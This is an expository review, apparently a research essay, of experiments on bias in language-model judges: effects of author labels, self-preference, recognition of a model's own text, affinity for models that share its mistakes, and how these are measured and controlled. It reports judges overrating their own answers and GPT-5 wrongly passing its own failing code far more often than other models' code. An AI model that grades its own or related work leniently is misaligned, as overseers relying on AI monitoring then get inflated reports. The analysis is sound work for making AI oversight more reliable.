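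Each item had a clean version that passed all its tests and a buggy version that differed by one edit and failed at least one test. The reviewer had to choose between merging the code and testing it first. Testing took 3 minutes and a merged bug wasted 2 hours, so merging saved time on average only if the chance of a bug was below 2.5% (3/120). The outcome was the probability the reviewer assigned to merging, averaged over the clean and buggy versions, so it measures how much the reviewer trusted the code rather than how well it spotted bugs.

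Naming any author made gpt-oss more cautious. It was most lenient towards OpenAI names and, among the model families, strictest towards Gemma names, for which it switched 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. But the largest penalty, a drop of 0.20, was for the label "an external assistant", which has no reputation. The model also recognised few of the names, and two of the ones it recognised were GPT models, so its leniency towards OpenAI could be partly a preference for names it knew.

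Qwen showed the opposite pattern. In English, every Claude name did better than every Qwen name, and its own family came last of the twelve. The experimenter then translated the instructions into Polish and Chinese, and left the code, the tag and the two answer words unchanged:

| Change in Qwen's probability of merging | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name, compared with no name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
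| Claude Opus 4.6, compared with no name | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |
| Qwen names, compared with other names it knew | −0.056 | +0.005 | −0.011 |
| American names, compared with Chinese names | +0.027 | −0.012 | −0.039 |

Several of the effects change sign between languages. In English, even an invented name raised Qwen's probability of merging, so part of the boost for Claude came from having a name at all. Subtracting the effect of an invented name leaves +0.11 for Claude Opus 4.6 in English, +0.05 in Polish and +0.11 in Chinese, the most consistent reaction in the table. Qwen's penalty for its own family nearly disappears outside English.

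The three reviewers ranked the names differently. In English, the rank correlations between them were +0.15 for Qwen and Gemma, −0.25 for Qwen and gpt-oss, and −0.14 for Gemma and gpt-oss, and none was clearly different from zero. Each reviewer's order was stable, so the differences weren't just noise. If all three had absorbed the same reputations from the internet, their rankings should have matched better. But two of the correlations rest on only seven names, too few to rule out moderate agreement. The reviewers also didn't consistently favour models from their own country.

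The experiment has other limits. One model wrote all 100 code items, of which the results use 63. The experimenter checked 10 of the 63 by hand, and an AI agent screened the other 53. All three reviewers ran with their reasoning mode off, and none had enough information about any model name from 2025 or 2026 to assess it.

The boost for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, must therefore come from the family name and not from anything Qwen had learned about that model.

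### Names and labels in other tasks

In another experiment, the judges seemed to share a ranking of model names, unlike the code reviewers. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated their own and each other's blog posts. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post.

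In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether judges favour answers labelled with their own name. Four models wrote plans for defending computer networks, then rated the plans on a six-point scale. Malacaria and Zhang swapped the names on the plans, so that Claude, for example, rated ChatGPT's plan under the name Claude. Compared with anonymous ratings, labelling a plan with the judge's own name changed the score by +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok. The average change was about zero, and they found no significant self-preference overall.

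This is weak evidence that no such preference exists. Each judge made only 27 comparisons, and an average of zero could result from real effects in opposite directions cancelling out. The anonymous round also included four other plans, one of them deliberately poor. If the judges saw only the four models' plans in the named round, as the description suggests, the two rounds differed in which plans were compared as well as in whether names were shown.

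Praise had a much larger effect than any model's name. When Malacaria and Zhang called a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44, still below the best plan's unlabelled score of 4.82. When they asked for numerical scores in a looser prompt that didn't mention reducing risk, the poor plan beat the best one in 71% of cases.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, shows that a small average effect can hide larger, opposite effects on individual documents. Popov wrote four documents and asked three judges to rate the writing from 0 to 10, changing only the author named in the filename. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a sample exam answer 0.75 points more under Claude's name than under a rival's, but gave a book extract 0.56 points less. Its average effect over the four documents was −0.10, compared with −0.04 for GPT-6.1 Sol and +0.05 for Gemini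 4 Argon.

With 152 ratings for every combination of judge, document and filename, these figures are precise for the four documents, but that is too few documents to generalise from. Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 AI-written texts. This time, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI's name than under a human one. The size of a label's effect still varied with the text, especially for Sonnet. How the judge received the document also mattered. Sonnet scored the exam answer about 0.7 points higher under Claude's name than under no name. In a small follow-up, this bonus disappeared when another Claude model passed Sonnet the same text in a prompt, and it became a penalty of about 0.3 points when Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

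A label can also change a judge's verdict without naming a specific model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of story ingredients and then rate the sets on a seven-point scale. They told the judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "your own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, and all ten judges gave higher average scores under it. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "your own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered those for feasibility.

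The ten judges shared a tendency that would make them disagree in a peer evaluation, because each would raise the score of a different author. A shared liking for tidy answers would make them agree. Hiding the authors' names removes the first effect but not the second, so the judges look more alike than they would if they knew whose work they were reading. To see both effects, researchers need to collect each verdict with and without the name, in more than one language and on many texts.

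## Do models favour their own answers?

A judge can still treat its own answer differently when the names are removed, because it may recognise its own writing or just prefer writing of that kind. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a model that writes the best answers in a group should often pick its own. Since 2024, researchers have often tried to subtract the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that quality explains.

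### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. Each model then saw its own summary next to another, both unlabelled, and chose the better one in one prompt and the one it had written in a separate prompt. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

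Comparing two models' scores can reveal self-preference without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If both models judged quality the same way, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so at least one model favours its own summaries. The study's real scores added up to more than 100% for every pair of judges.

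Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it, roughly along a straight line. Better writing didn't explain the rise, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before the training. Copies of the models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing two summaries by length or number of vowels, fell on the same line.

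Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though they say the correlation doesn't prove it. The results from the copies trained on unrelated tasks also fit another explanation. Training on recognition made GPT-3.5 more confident in its choices. If a model already leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions, anything that makes it more confident will raise both scores, whether or not one causes the other.

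The models also recognised their own summaries inconsistently. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, it almost always answered no, even when it had. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places, so its results depend on small differences in probability.

### Predictability

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

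perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where each p is the probability the model gave to a token before seeing it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it had to guess among four equally likely options each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing tokens it considered likely.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight chat models, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement:

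bias = agreement when people chose the judge's own answer − agreement when people chose the other answer

GPT-4 had the largest bias. When people chose GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they chose the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (42.5%), a difference of 52 percentage points. In one case, someone asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects and then gave a similar list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both chose GPT-3.5's answer, while GPT-4 chose its own.

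The figure of 0.520 probably overstates GPT-4's favouritism. People chose its answer in 88% of these pairs, so the cases where they chose the other answer were probably often close calls. A fair but imperfect judge would also make more mistakes on close calls.

To test the predictability account, they used six open models whose probabilities they could read, and grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Most judges chose the more predictable answer more often, and four showed this tendency more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text, so for those four, authorship seemed to have no effect beyond predictability.

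The main gap in Wataoka and colleagues' evidence is that they couldn't compute perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. They found that newer Llama models favour predictable answers more than people do, but those models judged only other models' answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, which is some evidence against the perplexity explanation. Perplexity and self-recognition could both be part of the explanation, since a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is.

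### Votes for right and wrong answers

Another approach is to use questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 11 judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven rival models on MATH500 (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming). When only one of the two answers is correct, a judge's vote for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is the correct one and "harmful", in the paper's terms, if it is not.

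Qwen2.5-72B was the strongest judge, and 96.57% of its votes for itself on MATH500 were legitimate. But when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it voted for itself 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Weaker models did this less often.

The two MATH500 figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a judge is right and its rival wrong on 960 questions, and the reverse is true on 40. If the judge votes for itself on all 960 and on 34 of the 40, then 96.6% of its votes for itself are legitimate, even though it votes for itself on 85% of the questions it got wrong.

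A model can back 85% of its own mistakes without favouring its own answers. If it believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then vote for "Sydney" over "Canberra", whoever wrote it. The model's mistakes are also concentrated on questions it finds hard, where its verdicts are less reliable anyway.

On open-ended tasks, too, a judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better, but there is no answer key to check them against. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdicts of uninvolved models instead. These verdicts show which answer other models consider worse, but not why the judge voted for that answer.

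### The equally wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison, which works like this:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or worse than a rival's.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also wrong, or also worse than the rival's.
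4. Put this answer in place of the judge's own, repeat the comparison with the same rival answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If several models can supply a substitute, the method averages over them. The second comparison doesn't include the judge's own answer, so self-preference can't explain a vote for the substitute. The method counts only the difference between the two probabilities as evidence of self-preference.

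Suppose, in an invented example, that a judge compares 100 of its own answers with a rival's. Its answer is better in 60 cases, and it votes for itself in 90% of them, or 54. Its answer is worse in the other 40, and it votes for itself in half of them, or 20. It therefore votes for itself 74 times although its answer is better only 60 times, which gives a raw bias of 0.14.

Roytburg and colleagues split this figure into credit the judge didn't earn and merit it failed to recognise:

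bias = (1 − A) × I − A × (1 − L)

A is the share of cases in which the judge's own answer is better, L is how often it votes for itself in those cases, and I is how often it votes for itself in the rest. Here, A × L − (1 − A) × I = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14.

Suppose we replace the judge's 40 worse answers with equally bad ones from another model, and the judge votes for these 45% of the time. The judge then favours its own bad answers by only 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, or 2 votes in 40. It would have cast the other 18 votes for the other model's bad answers too.

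Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, which covered 37,448 pairs in total. About 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The table shows some of the individual results, and its third column is calculated by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Same for another model's worse answer | Difference (points) | Cases |
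|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval (general requests) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The last row comes from a repeat of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, in which GPT-4 had seemed to favour its own summaries. With the control, GPT-4 was more likely to choose an inferior summary if another model had written it than if GPT-4 had. OpenAI's GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on GPT-5's judgements.

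Much of the reduction to 10.4% comes from the crudeness of the old measure. It counts any probability that a judge gives to its own worse answers as self-preference, so a judge that guessed at random would score 50%. The control removes the part of the score that guessing would produce. The 10.4% is also an average over judges with opposite tendencies. A statistically clear excess remains in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and for large Qwen models it is often 10 to 20 points. Self-preference therefore looks small on average but substantial in some judges. However, the largest excess on MATH500 is based on only 20 questions, because strong models make few mistakes there.

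### Is the control fair?

A substitute answer can be wrong in a different way from the judge's own answer. If the judge answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the substitute is "Melbourne", the judge will prefer "Sydney" because it treats that answer as correct, and the control will count this as self-preference. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. The researchers also got similar results when they used only substitutes from models of similar overall accuracy.

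The control could also hide part of the favouritism, if some of the substitutes come from models related to the judge and the judge favours those models. The published test covers only cases where the judge's own answer is worse, so it doesn't rule out a judge favouring its own good answers over equally good ones from other models.

On open-ended tasks, calling two answers "equally bad" only means that uninvolved models preferred the same rival answer to both. One could still be much worse than the other. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where both answers are wrong.

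The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason in writing before voting. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, judges that did this voted for their own wrong answers less often. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased self-preference in Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge notice that an answer is wrong without making it less likely to favour its own wrong answers over those of other models.

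### Grading one criterion at a time

A judge might favour its own answers less when it follows a detailed rubric than when it makes an overall choice. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 judges that answered a yes/no question about each criterion. Some criteria came from IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", and others from LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test. A computer can check both kinds, so the correct verdicts are known.

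They looked only at criteria that an answer failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1, and only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, the ratios were 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5.

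GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and its large ratio shows that its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code. It may still have rejected most of its own bad code, since a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20.

Strong models fail mainly on difficult tests, where mistakes are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared programs of similar difficulty. In this comparison, GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next hardest. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains more of its result than of GPT-5's.

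This check doesn't rule out a blind spot. A programmer who misreads the instructions may write a bug and then miss it when reviewing the code, without being biased towards their own work. The same could happen when a model judges a program it wrote. To distinguish a blind spot from bias, researchers would need the model to judge programs with the same bug written by other models, as in the "Sydney" example.

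The third set of criteria came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of these criteria are matters of judgment, so the reference labels were majority verdicts from five models. Relative to how they scored other models, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by about 10.9. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on many of the others. Not every model favoured itself. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own failures 0.71 times as often as those of unrelated models.

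Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference without removing it. On IFEval, the bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against criteria. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias further, but some remained.

### Judges that prefer other models' answers

Llama 4 Maverick isn't an isolated case. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models and found that nine favoured their own answers less than the baseline, eight favoured them more, and three were close to neutral. Each model answered 100 general requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

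Each judge compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. As a baseline, the judge also compared two equally good answers by other models, one of which the researchers had marked in advance as the target. Self-preference is then

how often the judge firmly picks its own answer − how often it firmly picks the target

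LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of cases and the target in 43.4%, a difference of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, with 19.3% and 42.2%, a difference of −0.229. Both models usually identified the better answer when one answer was much better (87% and 84% correct), so skill as a judge doesn't guarantee impartiality.

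The baseline doesn't seem to remove the effects of general preferences for a certain style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that always writes long answers and always picks the longer of two would pick its own answer nearly every time against shorter ones. An arbitrary target would be the longer answer only about half the time, so its baseline would be about 50%. Subtracting that baseline would leave a self-preference score of about +0.5, even though the judge would treat anyone's long answers the same way. The baseline does correct for inconsistency, since a judge that often changes its choice when the order of the answers changes will rarely pick anything firmly.

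The quality scores are also rather rough. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, about twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. When three people sorted a difficult sample of the answers, their groupings matched the automatic labels of "equal" and "unequal" 79.8% of the time. Some pairs labelled "equal" must therefore have contained one answer that was better than the other.

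The most recent experiment found self-preference in every judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, models ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank it got from the other seven judges. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and only 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B.

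These figures don't allow a fair comparison of bias between models, because a model whose answers other judges already rank near the top has little room to rank them higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers at about 1.04 on average, where 1 is first place, and the other judges ranked them at about 2.01, so its bias of 0.97 is almost as high as it could be. Scores can also mislead, because some judges are stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra is strict with its own answers and even stricter with other models' answers. It gave its own answers 0.75 points less on a five-point scale than other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher.

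In the same experiment, Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer for 200 of the questions, and the average bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. If judges favoured their own answers because they knew they had written them, this information should have increased the bias, unless the judges had already recognised their own writing. Removing the rubric also made almost no difference, and the average bias was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The most likely cause of self-preference is therefore the content or style of the answers. The bias also appeared in simulated consultations with patients, but was about half as large.

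Yang's and Ansari's results differ partly because they tested different models on different tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalued its own answers to general requests, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than other judges did. Both experiments also measure quality by other models' opinions. No doctors' verdicts were available for the medical answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the other seven judges about its own answers.

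### What self-preference could imply about values

Self-preference makes each judge favour a different author, as the "your own" label did in the story-ingredient experiment, so it can't explain why judges from different developers agree. The exception would be if judges also favour models similar to themselves, since two related judges could then favour the same authors.

Whether self-preference reveals anything about a single model's values depends on its cause. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer because it thinks the answer is right, the vote shows a mistake about mathematics or geography. If it votes for a text because the wording is predictable, the vote shows a preference for familiar wording, which models with almost any values could have. If it votes for a text because it recognises itself as the author, that would be closer to loyalty. But nobody in these experiments told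 the judges that the winning model would gain anything, so the votes don't show that a model would help itself or its copies when something was at stake.

A model may favour its own answers because it writes and judges by the same criteria. GPT-4 opened its list of blue items by explaining that it couldn't see objects, and then voted for the answer with that explanation. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may judge answers by the policies they were themselves trained to follow. If so, the same preference would guide both a model's answers and its verdicts, which is part of what it means to have a value.

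Researchers could test this by moving the explanation to the other answer. If GPT-4 then preferred GPT-3.5's list, it would be following a criterion and not favouring its own work. This result would still not show that GPT-4 values honesty about its limits, because it might only prefer a stock phrase. To show that, GPT-4 would also have to acknowledge its limits when no familiar phrase fits.

The models that undervalue their own answers show that a model can write one kind of answer and prefer another as a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually picked a different kind of answer from the one it wrote when the two were supposedly equally good. It might be unable to write the answers it likes best, or it might judge by a standard that has little influence on what it writes. In either case, the answers it picks as a judge are a poor guide to the answers it will give.

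## Do judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do?

Unlike self-preference, affinity bias could lead different judges to overrate the same author model. To test for it, researchers need to measure how alike two models are, then check whether judges give answers from models similar to themselves higher scores than those answers deserve.

### Measuring similarity by mistakes

Researchers can compare two models' internal workings or their outputs. Similarity in outputs, called functional similarity, is easier to measure because commercial developers rarely let outsiders see a model's internals. The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer. This rises with accuracy, so any two accurate models will look similar. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions. For two models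 with 50% accuracy, the figure is 25%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies. Kappa uses how often each model picks option A or B, which means little in a multiple-choice test because the options could come in any order.

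CAPA builds on an older measure, error consistency, which counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways would look identical. It also ignores how confident the models are. CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option. If both models picked an option at random according to these probabilities, the chance that they would pick the same one is

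p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + p₁(C)p₂(C) + …

Observed agreement is the average of this sum over all the questions.

For chance agreement, imagine two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. Both models pick the correct option with probability m₁m₂, and both pick a wrong one with probability (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). If each spreads its wrong choices evenly over the n − 1 wrong options, they pick the same wrong one 1/(n − 1) of the time. So

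chance agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models take a test with four options per question and are certain of every answer, so each model's m is its accuracy. Their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7, and they give the same answer to 75% of the questions. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. CAPA is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.17 / 0.42, or about 0.40.

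Goel and colleagues read a higher CAPA as a sign of more similar mistakes, but pairs with the same CAPA can differ in how often their mistakes match. On 100 questions, these two models could both be right on 65 and give the same wrong answer on 10, or both be right on 70 and give the same wrong answer on 5. In the first case, they match on two-thirds of the 15 questions they both get wrong. In the second, they match on only a quarter of 20, less than the third expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random.

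Differences in difficulty between questions also raise CAPA. If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets half of the others right, CAPA is 0.2, even though the models share no more mistakes on the hard questions than chance would produce.

### Marking answers without a key

To test for affinity bias, Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions that make sense without answer options from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

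A model's score is the share of its answers that the judge marked right. Scores rose with similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy. A weak model is less similar to a good judge and also deserves a lower score. A partial correlation removes this effect by subtracting the part of the scores and similarities that accuracy predicts, then correlating what is left. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for all nine judges. They are imprecise because there are only 38 or 39 models per judge, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

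A regression on the same data shows how large the effect is. The table gives the change in a model's score, in percentage points, for four of the judges.

| Judge | Partial correlation | CAPA higher by 0.1, same accuracy | Accuracy higher by 10 points, same CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | +4.9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | +4.7 | +10.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 | +7.1 | +6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | +11.5 | +5.3 |

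The regression controls for multiple-choice accuracy, but the judges marked written answers, and some models were better at one format than the other. Goel and colleagues checked this by giving five models the correct options and having them mark the written answers. Most models scored about 5 to 10 points lower in writing than on multiple choice, but the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did unusually well. Qwen2.5-7B's written answers may therefore have been better than one would expect from its 41%, which would make its high score less surprising. Three of the five markers were Qwen or Gemma models, but having the correct answers left them less room for favouritism.

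### Common errors can produce the same result

Shared mistakes could also explain the result that Goel and colleagues interpret as affinity bias. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer right whichever model gives it, and models similar to the judge will give that answer more often.

Imagine a judge that solves every question itself and marks an answer right only if it matches its own. The score it gives a model is then just the rate at which the two agree, and rearranging the formula for CAPA gives

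score = chance agreement + CAPA × (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose this judge has an accuracy of 0.8 and marks two models with accuracies of 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.58, as before. If one model has a CAPA of 0 and the other has a CAPA of 0.40, the first scores 58% and the second scores 75%. The two models are equally accurate and the judge has no favourites, but their scores differ by 17 points. Across many models, such a judge would produce a partial correlation close to 1. Goel and colleagues found correlations well below that, so favouritism isn't needed to explain them.

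Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) carried out this calculation with real answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the most accurate model from each developer as the answer key for a public set of test results, and scored the other models by how often they matched it. None of the models gave a verdict, so favouritism was impossible. Each "judge" still overrated models less accurate than itself, and in some cases it overrated models from its own developer much more than others. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it counted their right answers as wrong where it had made a mistake.

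*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) classes a wrong verdict caused by missing knowledge as a judgment error. It uses "judgment bias" only for a judge that responds to features unrelated to quality. By this definition, the imaginary judge makes errors but has no bias.

To separate favouritism from common errors, researchers could compare a judge's verdicts on the same wrong answer from a similar model and a dissimilar one. This extends the equally-wrong-answer control for self-preference to other authors. In an invented example, a judge marks 100 wrong answers from each of two models:

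| Author | Marked right: wrong answers the judge also believes | Marked right: other wrong answers | Marked right: all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 of 100 |
| Dissimilar model | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |

The judge passes 75 of the similar model's wrong answers and 50 of the other model's. The whole gap arises because the similar model shares the judge's mistakes more often. For both models, the judge passes 90% of the wrong answers it believes and 40% of the rest. If it passed more of the similar model's answers within each of these two groups, that would be evidence of affinity bias. The judge could then be responding to the way the similar model explains its answers, which could be tested by removing the explanations.

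Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not show causation. They suggest that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is hard. Comparing identical wrong answers would be easier, since it requires no new models.

The same ambiguity affects work on models that check solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check their own and one another's solutions on nine tasks with answer keys. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

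Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and a checker accepts 54 of the 60 correct solutions. If the checker also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones, 54 of the 66 accepted solutions are correct (82%), a gain of 22 percentage points. If it instead accepts 32 of the wrong ones, only 54 of 86 are correct (63%), and the gain is 3 percentage points.

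In the experiment, the gain from having one model check another's solutions shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Favouritism within a model family or blind spots shared by its members could cause this. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why models gain little from checking their own work. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, so the same model may already have checked for any remaining mistakes and missed them.

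### How often models share a mistake

Models often make the same mistakes, so shared errors could explain why judges give similar models high scores. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 71 models on HELM, a collection of test results from Stanford, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

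On the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same answer by about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A judge from a different company can therefore still make many of the same mistakes as the model it judges.

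More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Average similarity was higher in the more accurate groups on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

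Faulty answer keys could explain part of why more accurate models seem to share more of their mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 questions out of 100. If two models both answer those 3 correctly, they will be marked as making the same 3 mistakes. That is a small share of the total if each model is marked wrong on 40 questions, but nearly a third if each is marked wrong on 10.

Models also choose some wrong options more often than others, which the figures for random choices ignore. If models that get a question wrong choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models that both get it wrong will make the same choice 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), not 33%. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this. For each pair of models, it used the other models' mistakes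 to estimate how hard each question was and how likely a model was to choose each wrong option.

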